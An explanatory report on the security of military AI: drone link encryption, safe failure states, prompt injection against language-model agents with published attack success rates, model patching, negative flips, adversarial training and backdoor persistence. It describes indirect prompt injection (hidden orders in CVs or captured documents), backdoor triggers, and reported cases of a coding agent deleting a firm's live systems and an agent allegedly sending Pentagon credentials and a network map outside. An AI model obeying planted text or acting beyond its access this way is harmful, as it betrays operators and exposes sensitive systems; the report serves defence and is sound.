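### Links without encryption or proof of sender

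Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Authentication proves who sent the message and that nobody changed it on the way. A military drone's radio link usually needs both, because an enemy who can read the link learns what the drone sees, and one who can forge messages may be able to give the drone orders or send its operator false reports.

The best-known failure to encrypt became public in December 2009, when *Insurgents Hack U.S. Drones* (Gorman, Dreazen and Cole, 2009) reported in the Wall Street Journal that militants in Iraq had been watching live video from American Predator drones. The drones sent the video to the ground unencrypted, so anyone with suitable equipment could receive it. The militants used SkyGrabber, a $26 program that a Russian company had written to pick up music, films and other files from satellite broadcasts.

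US forces learned of the interception in late 2008, when they captured a militant whose laptop contained drone footage. In July 2009 they found much more footage on other laptops. They had to rely on captured computers because listening to a broadcast leaves no trace in the transmitter's logs.

Officials said there was no evidence that militants had taken control of a drone or interfered with its flight. The Christian Science Monitor's *Predator drone download by Iraqi insurgents wasn't 'hacking'* objected to the Journal's headline for suggesting otherwise. In security terms, this was a loss of confidentiality, not integrity. The militants could still have used the video to work out which roads and buildings the Americans were watching, although one defence official said the interception had compromised no missions.

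The government had known about the open link since the Bosnian campaign of the 1990s. According to Gorman and colleagues, the Pentagon assumed that local adversaries wouldn't know how to exploit it. This assumption violated the principle of open design, under which a system should stay secure even if the enemy understands how it works. The assumption may have been reasonable for a few years, but the aircraft stayed in service while receivers became cheap.

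*Intercepting U.S. Surveillance Videos* (2009), a commentary published on Columbia University's computer-science site the day after the report, also suggested practical reasons for leaving the video unencrypted. Equipment for encrypting video was uncommon when engineers designed the Predator in the mid-1990s, and could have added considerable cost and weight. Keys were another problem because many ground stations receive the same broadcast and each needs a key. With a simple scheme, an enemy who captures one station can read everything. If soldiers can't load the keys reliably under fire, a unit may lose the video when it needs it most.

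The commentary was more critical of the defence that the signals were weak and travelled only in a straight line. The distance to the horizon from height h is about √(2Rh), where R is the Earth's radius, so a drone at 1,500 metres over flat ground has a line of sight to ground receivers just under 140 kilometres away. A good antenna can make up for low signal power.

By 2009 the repair required new equipment on each aircraft and changes to many parts of the network between drones and operators. Some officials also worried that encryption would slow the sharing of urgent video with allies. An official told reporters on 17 December that the military had fixed the problem, according to AFP's *US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents* (2009). But the Journal's sources had just said that encryption work was still under way and that it wasn't clear whether the problem was completely resolved.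 Meanwhile, the Air Force was buying hundreds of newer Reaper drones with much the same weakness.

As far as these reports show, neither the Predator nor its video link depended on machine learning. The case is relevant because an AI system sends the same sort of data. If the hypothetical reconnaissance drone broadcast its labels openly, an enemy could see the model's output, which outsiders usually can't, and learn which vehicles it missed. The enemy could then adjust the vehicles' camouflage until the model missed more of them.

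Encryption alone wouldn't protect that drone from forged corrections. To detect them, the drone and the operator's radio need a shared secret key. The radio uses the key to calculate a short code from each message and sends the two together. The drone repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. Each message also needs a number that never repeats, or an enemy could record a valid order and send it again. These checks apply complete mediation to a radio link, and they are far easier to include at the start than to add to aircraft already in service.

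### No safe state when an input is wrong

A system that checks its inputs also needs a plan for what to do when it rejects them. In May 2025, the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that ran on Anduril's Lattice software. The boats rejected their inputs, idled automatically and sat motionless in the water, becoming a hazard to other vessels in the exercise. Crews worked overnight, towing boats to shore until 9 a.m. The Wall Street Journal's *'We Do Fail … a Lot'* (2025) revealed the episode, and Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown* reproduces its account.

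Accounts differ on how many boats idled. The Journal's text seems to refer to all 30, The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* says over a dozen, and Anduril said only several. The Navy said the exercise was handled safely, but in a follow-up report four sailors accused the company of misguiding the military and warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was corrected and checked immediately. According to Chomsky, Anduril attributed the towing to a software fault and said it had fixed the fault before testing resumed.

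No attacker was involved, and nobody has published a detailed account of the fault, but the incident shows the limits of refusing doubtful requests as a safety principle. Saltzer and Schroeder could fairly call a refusal safe on a file server, where the worst outcome is usually an annoyed user who reports the problem. A boat that refuses a doubtful command can still drift into another ship.

A separate Navy test off California in July 2025 showed that stopping can be dangerous. One drone boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another hit it from the side, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. The Japan Times (2025) reported that rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, built the two boats. The stalled boat's software may have been at fault, but the moving boat also failed to avoid it, so a safe state has to account for what nearby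 machines will do.

The right response depends on the machine and its surroundings. A boat in open water might slow down, hold its position, switch on its lights and broadcast its location. In a busy channel, it might do better to follow its last valid course for a minute, then leave the traffic. If a small aircraft lands where it is, the enemy may recover it and copy its model's weights, so its designers might have it fly home by a stored route instead. For a recognition model, a safe response to a damaged picture is to report "unknown" and alert the operator instead of repeating the last label.

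In a conflict, an enemy could cause such failures deliberately. If a malformed message makes a boat idle, anyone who can transmit one can stop the boat, and a fleet with identical software may stop all at once. The boat should therefore discard any message that lacks proof of its sender and carry on. It should change its behaviour only when no valid command arrives within a set time, or when its own sensors disagree. Testers can check this cheaply by sending wrong, late and garbled inputs to one boat in a tank before the Navy puts 30 to sea.

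## What new openings do language-model agents create on military networks?

A language model has no reliable way to discard commands in the text it reads that carry no proof of their sender, which a drone boat's software can do. Someone who writes a document that reaches the model may therefore be able to give it orders. If the model only answers questions, the usual damage is a wrong answer, but an outsider who misleads an agent may gain the use of its tools.

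### Instructions and data in one stream

Security engineers often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack on databases that they know how to prevent. Programs use the language SQL to give commands to a database. Suppose a personnel website asks for a surname and pastes whatever the visitor types into a command. If the visitor types SQL instead of a surname, the database runs it as part of the command, because it receives only the finished text, with nothing marking which part the visitor typed.

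Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a gap for the surname, and sends the surname separately. The database interprets the command before it fills the gap, so it treats the surname as a value to look up, whatever characters it contains.

A language model takes in the operator's instructions, the user's question and any outside document as one sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a likely next token from the whole sequence. It has no separate channel for data. Developers can put tags around the document or train the model to favour the operator's instructions. Both help, but tags, like reserved separators, are only more tokens in the sequence, and the preference for the operator is a learned tendency rather than a fixed rule.

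*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, states that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data in a prompt. He thinks there is a good chance that nothing will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection. He also warns against filtering for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

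Prompt injection is mainly a design flaw. Training makes models prone to following planted text, but the danger arises when designers build a system as if outside text could not have influenced the model's output.

An attacker without an account on the network can manipulate a language-model agent by planting instructions in material it processes for someone else, which security engineers call indirect prompt injection. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. A military agent that summarizes captured documents and intercepted messages would be unusually exposed, since the enemy wrote most of what it reads. This military example is an inference, but a civilian product has had this kind of flaw. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the office assistant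 Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract data without any action by the user. EchoLeak's CVE identifier names the assistant, which fits NVIDIA's view that such flaws belong to applications.

### What a misled agent can do

David C suggests thinking of a language model as a "confused deputy", a program with wide permissions that someone with fewer permissions tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models inherently confusable. He advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can call.

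The permissions that designers give an agent determine how much harm an error can do, even when the model and its error rate stay the same. For example, an agent might help a supply officer by reading e-mail from outside firms. If it can only display summaries to the officer, an instruction planted in an e-mail can make it falsify a summary. If it can also search the unit's files and send e-mail, the same instruction can make it find a delivery schedule and send it out. An agent with an administrator's login could create accounts or change the network's settings.

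Broad permissions are dangerous even without an attacker. The Freedom of the Press Foundation recounts how a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live software and backups of PocketOS, a company that serves car-rental firms. The developer had given the agent access to the production environment, which customers were using.

When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's, according to a rule David C relays from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. An agent reading an intercepted enemy message would then have no privileges, because the enemy has none. It could still write a summary, but a person or an ordinary program would have to decide whether to act on it.

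This rule removes much of the convenience that makes agents attractive. One compromise is to have an officer approve each action the agent proposes, but an officer who receives hundreds of requests a day will probably start approving them unread, much as weapon operators learned to ignore a warning light that was always red.

The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry, goes further and advises against using agents in national security and other sensitive settings. It also advises against any agent that reads untrusted data and can also run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems. Taken literally, this would exclude most coding agents, because they routinely read outside libraries and documentation. David C accepts some remaining risk, but says a language model may be a poor fit for a system whose security can't tolerate that risk. His test is more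 practical, since it would permit an agent that drafts routine contracts and rule out one that controls a network's encryption keys.

### How often the attacks succeed

AI companies now publish measured success rates for prompt injection, many of them in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The results depend heavily on the agent's environment and how many attempts the attacker gets. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, VentureBeat reported. When it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with added safeguards.

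Repeated attempts help an attacker less than they would if each attempt were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack on the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate would reach about 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Evidently, some situations withstand many attempts while others fail after a few, so an average is a poor guide to the risk in the particular task an army wants to automate.

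Added safeguards substantially reduced the success of attacks in some settings. In Anthropic's test of a browser agent, an automated attacker combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. Its attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. For Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, safeguards cut the success rate of single attacks on coding tasks from 7.03% to 2.09%, according to VentureBeat.

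Newer models also resist attacks better on their own. Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026 with results on a benchmark it had built with the security firm Gray Swan and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. According to TechFeed, the benchmark included 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios of coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, but adds that OpenAI had admitted in December that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

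OpenAI reports separate results for orders typed directly to the model and orders hidden in outside material. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives failure rates for GPT-5.6 Sol of about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for hidden ones. For GPT-6 Sol in October, Cross's figures correspond to 0.01% and 2.87%. The rate for hidden attacks matters more for an agent that reads enemy documents. If an enemy planted orders in 100 documents, and they worked as often as OpenAI's test attacks on GPT-6 Sol, about three would succeed.

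The direct attacks on GPT-5.6 came from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find such weaknesses. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that the company uses it to improve its models before wider release. A low failure rate against GPT-Red may therefore partly reflect earlier exposure to its attacks.

An agent that resists every attack in a test can still be vulnerable to a new one. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a case from August in which an outside firm tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for the company. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed his own attack, which worked in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of trials. His attack was different from those in the firm's test, and the 720 runs without a success rule out success rates above about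 0.4% only for attacks like the ones tested.

Independent figures show that some models are much easier to compromise than others. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, as reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, found that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was compromised 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3%. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a figure of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nemotron is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Armed forces have reason to want such models because they work on a closed network with no link to the supplier. On these figures, a force that chose one for secrecy could make its agents much easier to mislead unless it added its own protections.

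An enemy can't query the drone's vehicle recognizer, but it can rehearse an attack on a commercial model by renting a public version of ChatGPT or Gemini. The military versions may behave differently, though presumably not enough to make rehearsal useless. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. An enemy who has already refined the attack on a public model will leave fewer failures in the log.

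### Language models on the Pentagon's networks

The Pentagon has spread these models through its workforce quickly. In June 2026 its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that monthly AI users had grown from about 80,000 to 1.5 million in six months, according to Military Times' *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (2026). He expected three-quarters of the department to use AI in some way by the end of the year. Many users reach the models through GenAI.mil.

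The clearest public limit on the portal is the classification of the data it can handle. Breached.company describes Google's Gemini for Government, like ChatGPT, as cleared for unclassified use. Early in 2026, Scientific American reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to loosen their safeguards on the Pentagon's unclassified systems. Those safeguards presumably concern which requests the models refuse, not whether planted text can mislead them.

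Claude, by contrast, was already in use on classified systems. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a CSET researcher and former Pentagon official, described it as closer to a chatbot than to a free-roaming agent. It ran on top of existing software in tightly controlled places and had no connection to "effectors", the equipment that carries out physical actions. That setup limits what a planted order could achieve, whatever the model's error rate.

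Limiting a model to unclassified work gives less protection than it may appear to. A supply clerk's question about fuel, a travel request and a draft contract may each be harmless, but together they can reveal where a unit is going. Foreign Policy In Focus' *The Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* cites research finding that people often disclose more to conversational software than to other people or to questionnaires, and argues that daily use makes people less cautious. The article is commentary and doesn't document a leak, but the more staff enter into the system, the more a misled agent with permission to search it could reveal.

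### A contractor's agent on an unclassified network

Limits on an official portal don't apply to an agent that someone brings in from outside. On 29 October 2026, Vittoria Elliott reported in WIRED, citing unnamed sources, that a contractor for the consulting firm Accenture had connected a personal Claude Code account to a sensitive Pentagon system. Constantin (2026), in *Accenture contractor’s Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network*, summarizes the claims and notes that her own outlet had not verified them. Other press coverage also relies on WIRED, so it doesn't independently confirm the story.

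According to WIRED's sources, several intelligence agencies use the system. It holds controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive material that needs review before release. It runs on NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified network, which connects to the internet. The contractor allegedly gave the agent login credentials so that it could write code and set up cloud servers, which also gave it administrative access and let it bypass the normal login controls. The sources say the agent ran for about two months and appears to have sent the credentials, other passwords and a map of the network to an outside website.

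WIRED did not name the website but reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had flagged it as high-risk because of a flaw that could let attackers steer a coding agent into stealing credentials. The sources also say that Accenture did not initially report the incident to the government, although contractors must report cyber incidents within 72 hours of discovery. TechRadar's *It’s 100 percent a national security threat* treats the credential leak as confirmed but offers no additional evidence, so the other accounts are safer in saying only that it appears to have happened.

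Accenture told WIRED that the allegations had been "thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit" and that it had met its legal and contractual obligations. The Defense Department said it does not comment on the status of its networks or systems. Anthropic referred WIRED to its usage policy, which forbids bypassing security controls without authorization, according to The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says*.

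Accenture has not said who investigated, or whether its denial covers the connection and the transfer of data. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* reports that there is no public evidence that anyone exploited the website's flaw in this incident, and that nobody has publicly established whether the 72-hour rule applied. The lack of public evidence of exploitation is weak reassurance, because an intruder who logged in with a valid password might look like the contractor.

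Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker, told WIRED that developers often test tools on NIPRNet before moving them to SIPRNet and JWICS, classified networks with no connection to outside networks. He said malicious code could behave normally on NIPRNet and then act differently on the classified networks. WIRED reported no indication that hackers had entered a classified system.

If the sources are right, the exposure occurred because a person gave an agent an administrator's identity and the agent could reach the internet. It did not require a successful prompt injection. It would be safer to give the agent its own account, with temporary credentials, permission to change only one code repository, and a short list of sites it may contact. The log would then show which actions were the agent's. These controls would also limit the damage from a prompt injection. A ban alone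 evidently wouldn't be enough, because the Pentagon was already barring its staff from using Claude after a dispute with Anthropic.

### Who answers for an agent's actions

Michael has discussed AI companies' responsibilities mainly in terms of the damage their models could do to other people's software. He said in June that companies must be "careful and thoughtful" about their models' potential as weapons, and named Anthropic's Mythos, which can find ways to exploit software vulnerabilities. An executive order that week created a clearinghouse through which companies can voluntarily have the Defense Department scan their systems for vulnerabilities before release. Michael said companies could give the government 30 days to examine such models, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had agreed this was sensible.

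An examination before release could reveal flaws in a company's product and give the government warning of what the model can attack. It can't show what permissions a contractor will later give an agent on a particular network, because the people who run that network decide them.

*Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (2026) reports a speech at a September conference by Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton, who commands the Pentagon's cyber defence and directs the agency that runs much of its network. Stanton said operators who want to release an agent on his networks must know what it is doing, be able to code, and understand ports and protocols, the numbered channels and rules by which computers communicate. An infantryman in combat may depend on a radio at the other end of the circuit, and Stanton called it an unacceptable risk that an agent could cut that soldier's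 communications by changing a setting nobody understands.

Stanton does not oppose automation, and said fixed defences will fail against attackers who use AI because it can chain together minor vulnerabilities that defenders used to leave alone. The Army is already developing agents to work on the Pentagon's network and has asked industry for help with AI-based defence. Requiring a person to understand each change may make an agent too slow to counter an automated attack, but without that check the agent may disconnect the troops it is supposed to protect. Operators could require human approval only for actions with serious consequences, so an agent could isolate an office laptop immediately but would need approval before changing a link to a unit in combat.

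Stanton suggested using digital twins, working software copies of a network, to forecast the effects of an agent's changes. Before a change is made on the real network, a twin can show that it would disconnect a radio. A twin is less useful for predicting which changes the agent will choose, because the agent may read a planted order on the live network that is missing from the copy. An ordinary program between the agent and the radio link could block any change that isn't on a fixed list, whether or not a planted order prompted it.

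## Can a trained model be patched as software is?

A trained model can only partly be patched the way software is. Engineers can usually change a model so that it stops making a particular mistake, but they can't find the place in the weights that caused it. They can seldom show that the mistake is gone for all similar inputs, or that the change didn't harm the model's other behavior.

Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, distinguish a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which reduces the vulnerability's impact without removing it. A program that stops an agent from cutting a radio link is a mitigation, because the agent's language model is still as easy to mislead as before. Much of what people call patching a model falls between the two.

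### Two repairs, step by step

Suppose a malformed picture crashes the drone's image decoder. A programmer reproduces the crash reliably, traces it to the line that copies the data, and adds the missing length check. She then tests the fix on the bad picture and on a stored set of pictures that every version must handle correctly, and releases it under a new version number. Users can then tell from the version number whether their copy has the flaw.

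Code repairs are often messier than this. A sensible repair of the vLLM vulnerability required changes to two separate programs, and PyTorch's restricted loading mode, which was itself a repair, turned out to be unsafe. But in both cases people could read the code and explain what was wrong.

Work on the canvas-covered tank starts the same way. The engineers replay the picture, and the model labels it "lorry" every time. But there is no faulty line of code to find, because the weights that produced this error are also used to recognize lorries, buses and uncovered tanks. The engineers can't tell from one picture whether the cloth, the outline or something in the background caused the error. So they collect more failures, with green canvas, brown canvas, wet canvas and netting, until they have a rough idea of how broad the problem is and can choose a repair.

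| Repair | What it can repair | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from the start | Mistakes that better data can correct | Whatever the new data doesn't cover, plus some new mistakes | Data, computing time and a complete new test |
| Fine-tuning (further training of the existing weights) | A narrow, known mistake | Most of the old model's behaviour, good and bad | Less computing, but the model may lose some of its earlier skill |
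| Adversarial training | Mistakes caused by the kinds of alteration used in training | Other kinds of alteration | Much more computing, and often lower accuracy on ordinary pictures |
| Editing weights directly | One association that engineers have managed to locate | Similar cases that depend on other weights | Cheap to do, hard to check |
| Filtering inputs | Known hostile inputs | The flaw itself, for anyone who gets past the filter | Delay and rejected good inputs |
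| Changing a threshold | Mistakes the model makes with low scores | Mistakes it makes with high scores | More missed targets or more false reports |
| Withdrawing the model | All harm from that model | The job it was doing | Loss of the function until a replacement arrives |

Fine-tuning is the obvious way to correct the error with the tank, but if the engineers show the model only covered tanks, it may learn to label everything under canvas a tank. They have to mix in covered lorries and many of the old pictures, then test the model on all three kinds. Editing weights looks more like a software patch, since engineers calculate a small change to a few numbers instead of retraining the model. Those numbers also affect other answers, so the edited model needs the same tests as a retrained one.

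Changing the threshold takes a minute but can do harm. If covered tanks score about 0.7 for "lorry", raising the drone's threshold from 0.6 to 0.75 removes the false label, but it also removes the correct label from every real lorry that scores between those numbers. If 150 in every 1,000 lorries score in that range, the drone stops reporting them to the operator, and it still doesn't report the tank.

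The National Academies describe filters, which process a model's inputs or outputs, as sometimes effective. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports of software flaws between the people who find them and the suppliers, wrote in 2020 that processing the inputs does not work against an adversary who knows about it. Both claims can be true, since a filter that flags large patches of canvas would work until the tank crew heard about it and switched to netting.

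Repairing code can also mean repairing the model, as when programmers replace an unsafe program for shrinking images. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model trained on images prepared one way doesn't transfer easily to images prepared another way without substantial retraining. A code fix that takes an afternoon may therefore require weeks of work on the model.

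Of the entries in the table, only withdrawing the model always counts as a fix, as Spring and colleagues use the term. The drone's operator would then watch the video unaided. Musser and colleagues expect that organizations will often decide against withdrawal, because removing one part of a complex system can have effects that are hard to predict.

An enemy can manipulate the decision to repair a model. Spring and colleagues describe an adversary who tampers with the benchmark data engineers use to check a working model. The model then seems to be getting worse for no known reason, and its owner wastes time and money retraining it. An enemy could fairly easily keep an army occupied this way if the army retrained after every bad score.

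### Regression and negative flips

Programmers call it a regression when an update breaks something that used to work. Nearly every update to a model causes one, and the usual measure of quality does not show it.

Suppose the drone's makers test an old and a new model on the same 10,000 images, and accuracy rises from 92% to 94%. The old model made 800 errors and the new one makes 600. That could mean that the update corrected 200 pictures and changed nothing else, but the images might also divide like this:

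| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 8,900 | 300 |
| **Old model wrong** | 500 | 300 |

The update fixed 500 errors and introduced 300. The negative flip rate is the share of all cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong:

NFR = (cases where the old model is right and the new one wrong) / (all cases) = 300 / 10,000 = 3%

Half of the new model's errors are therefore new. Operators who had worked with the old model may have learned that it misreads covered tanks and begun checking those by eye, but they have no such habit for the 300 new errors.

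*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues at Amazon, 2020) introduced this measure. It compared two copies of ResNet-152, a standard image classifier, that differed only in the random numbers from which training started. Both copies were right on 78.3% of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, but their results differed on 10.4% of the pictures. If each copy was right on half of those, replacing one with the other gives a negative flip rate of 5.2%, although nobody intended the update to change anything. Even replacing AlexNet, a much older and weaker classifier, with ResNet-152 produced a rate of 3%.

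Whether 3% is high depends on the new model's overall error rate. If the new model's errors in the drone example fell at random, they would hit 6% of the pictures that the old model got right, or 552 pictures. The example has 300 such errors, which is 54% of that number. Yan and colleagues call this ratio the relative negative flip rate. It was about 30% in their ImageNet test of plain retraining, which kept the same design and data. At that ratio, the drone update would cause about 170 new errors, so the invented example is on the pessimistic side for an update of that kind. An update that changes the design or the data could behave differently.

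They also found a way to reduce the problem. During training, the new model normally pays a penalty only for wrong answers. Their method, focal distillation, adds a second penalty:

total loss = L(new model's answer, correct label) + λ · [α + β · 1(old model was right)] · D(new model, old model)

D measures how far the new model's scores are from the old model's on the same picture. The term 1(old model was right) equals one if the old model was right and zero otherwise, so β adds a penalty for departing from the old model where it was correct. The smaller α applies to every picture, and λ sets the weight of the second penalty.

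On ImageNet, the best version of this method cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the new model's overall error rate rose from 30.29% to 30.47%. Per 10,000 pictures, that is about 400 fewer unexpected failures but 18 more errors in total, a trade-off most operators would probably accept. On iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, the negative flip rate fell from 7.77% to 2.71%, but total errors rose more, by 72 per 10,000. Simply giving extra weight to pictures that the old model got right did little on ImageNet and raised the negative flip rate to 11.07% on iNaturalist.

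Yan and colleagues got the lowest rate, 1.70% on ImageNet, by replacing both the old and the new model with groups of models whose answers are averaged. The group had 187 million weights, compared with 12 million for a single model. Yan and colleagues considered groups impractical for large-scale use because of the computation needed to run them, which would also be a problem for a small drone's computer.

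Those tests mostly reused the same training pictures, but a military update would usually add new ones. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that ordinary retraining on the enlarged data leads to a high negative flip rate, and proposes blending the weights of the old and new models to reduce it. *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) applies the same measure to active learning, in which developers keep adding data by choosing the examples most worth labelling. A drone programme might well work this way, sending home the pictures the model was least sure about.

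The measure counts all errors equally, although some matter more to a commander than others. Three hundred flips among civilian vans and 300 flips from "tank" to "lorry" both give 3%. A programme that took regression seriously would count flips separately for the most important labels and decide before the update how many it will accept. It would also need enough test pictures for each of those labels, because a test on only a few hundred could miss rare flips.

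### Does adversarial training hold?

Adversarial training turns the attack into a training exercise. For each picture, the engineers first search for the small alteration that raises the model's loss the most, as an attacker would. Then they adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered picture:

minimize over the weights: Σ max L(f(xᵢ + dᵢ), yᵢ), with each ‖dᵢ‖ ≤ ε

The inner search greatly increases the computation needed for adversarial training. If finding a good alteration takes ten gradient calculations, each training step needs about eleven instead of one.

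In 2020 CERT/CC called adversarial training the only well-tested defence against adversarial examples for a model that has to face hostile input. It judged that the method makes a model significantly harder to attack but does not guarantee that attacks will fail. In the cases it knew of, fooling a model took between seconds and weeks on ordinary computers. Making attacks slower is useful to an army, because a pattern that takes three weeks to compute may not be ready in time for a battle.

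The main limit is that engineers search only among alterations smaller than ε, or of other kinds they thought to include, and the model learns to withstand those. A tarpaulin changes pixel values by more than a small amount, so a search limited to small changes would miss it. In RAND's radar tests, retraining on pictures with metal reflectors restored nearly all of the detector's lost score, which shows that retraining can work well against a known trick. But the enemy would then presumably try something other than reflectors.

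Results from 2026 suggest the same for language models. Hidden orders worked somewhat less often on GPT-6 Sol than on GPT-5.6 Sol, but these figures don't show how much of the drop is due to OpenAI's training against GPT-Red. Claude Code got a perfect score in an outside test, but a researcher succeeded against it with a different attack. Because Claude Code is a whole product with several protections, this was not a test of adversarial training alone.

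Hardening a model can also make it vulnerable to some attacks it previously resisted. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) studied image classifiers that were more robust on average than their predecessors but were fooled by some adversarial examples that the older classifiers had resisted. The paper calls these cases robustness negative flips.

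They count robustness negative flips by running new attacks on each model. A picture is a robustness negative flip if they can find no alteration within the limit ε that fools the old model, but can find one that fools the new model. In an invented example, the old model withstands every attack on 500 of 1,000 pictures and the new one on 600. If only 450 pictures are in both groups, an update meant to improve security has made 50 pictures vulnerable, a rate of 5%. An enemy would therefore benefit from keeping the painted patterns that failed and trying them again after each update.

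Angioni and colleagues propose a remedy based on focal distillation. It trains the new model on altered images and penalizes it for departing from the old model wherever the old model withstood the alteration. In their experiments, this reduced both ordinary and robustness negative flips and did better than the alternatives they tried. A simpler combination of adversarial training and focal distillation was not very effective. These results depend on the strength of the test attacks, because failing to find an alteration that fools the model may only mean that the search was not thorough enough.

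A mathematical proof would avoid that difficulty. The National Academies note that engineers can prove particular networks are robust, but that these methods can be hard to apply to large networks. Even a successful proof covers only the alterations that engineers specified.

CSET's 2020 report *Hacking AI* said that new defences might give only a short-term advantage. It advised policymakers to seek robustness in the whole system, through redundant components and chances for people to intervene, which is still good advice. For the drone, this might mean adding a heat camera beside the ordinary one and having an operator check the picture before anyone fires, though neither would improve the model itself.

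### Do planted backdoors survive retraining?

A backdoor can survive retraining because training adjusts weights in proportion to how much they contribute to the model's errors on the pictures it is shown. Suppose a small yellow square triggers the backdoor. Ordinary pictures don't contain the square and the model does well on them, so the weights that respond to the square contribute almost nothing to the error, and further training on clean pictures hardly changes them. In practice, those weights usually also affect how the model processes other features, so a long retraining may damage the backdoor by accident, but engineers can't count on it.

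How well a repair works depends on what the defender knows:

- **The trigger.** The engineers can add pictures with yellow squares and the correct labels. This is the same job as the canvas-covered tanks, and it leaves the same doubt about squares of other sizes and colours.
- **The poisoned pictures.** The engineers can delete them and train again from the start with fresh weights. If they found all of them, the new model never learns the backdoor. This is the closest that a model comes to a proper software fix, and it costs as much as building the model did.
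- **Only that something may be wrong.** A programme that downloaded its initial weights may have none of the data behind them, so it can't clean the data. It can fine-tune and hope, or throw the weights away.

Searching for an unknown trigger by trial and error is slow even in an easy case. On a picture 32 pixels square, a solid-coloured patch of three by three pixels fits in 900 positions and, with 256 levels for each of three colours, can have about 16.8 million colours. Testing all 15 billion combinations at 1,000 a second would take nearly six months. Similar colours probably work alike, so a sensible search would skip most of them, and engineers who have the weights can use gradients to look for patches that push every picture towards one label. But a trigger could also be something other than a patch, such as a certain kind of vehicle beside a certain kind of tree.

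The remedies for negative flips may make a backdoor more likely to survive retraining. Focal distillation trains a new model to match the old one's answers, most strongly where those answers matched the labels. If poisoned pictures with false labels are still in the training data, the method treats the old model's planted behaviour as correct and trains the new model to copy it. Weight blending carries over part of the old weights directly. A programme that suspects a backdoor should therefore probably train a new model from scratch and accept more negative flips.

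It should also repeat its tests on the compressed model that the drone will carry. These are all reasons to treat a backdoored model much as NVIDIA suggests, as a particular file that everyone should identify and stop using.

### Should model flaws go through the same channels as software flaws?

On 19 March 2020 CERT/CC published a note about classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps that reduce the loss. CERT/CC warned that anyone who can influence the input to such a classifier can, with enough effort, make it give a wrong answer of their choosing. The examples included stickers on a road surface that made a Tesla change lanes on a closed course.

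The note follows CERT/CC's format for ordinary software, and several parts of the form didn't fit. Under "Solution", CERT/CC wrote that it knew of no specific practical solution, and recommended adversarial training and layers of ordinary protection. It notified no suppliers because the warning named no product. The severity fields are blank, so the page shows a score of zero, and a security team that sorted its warnings by severity would have put this one last.

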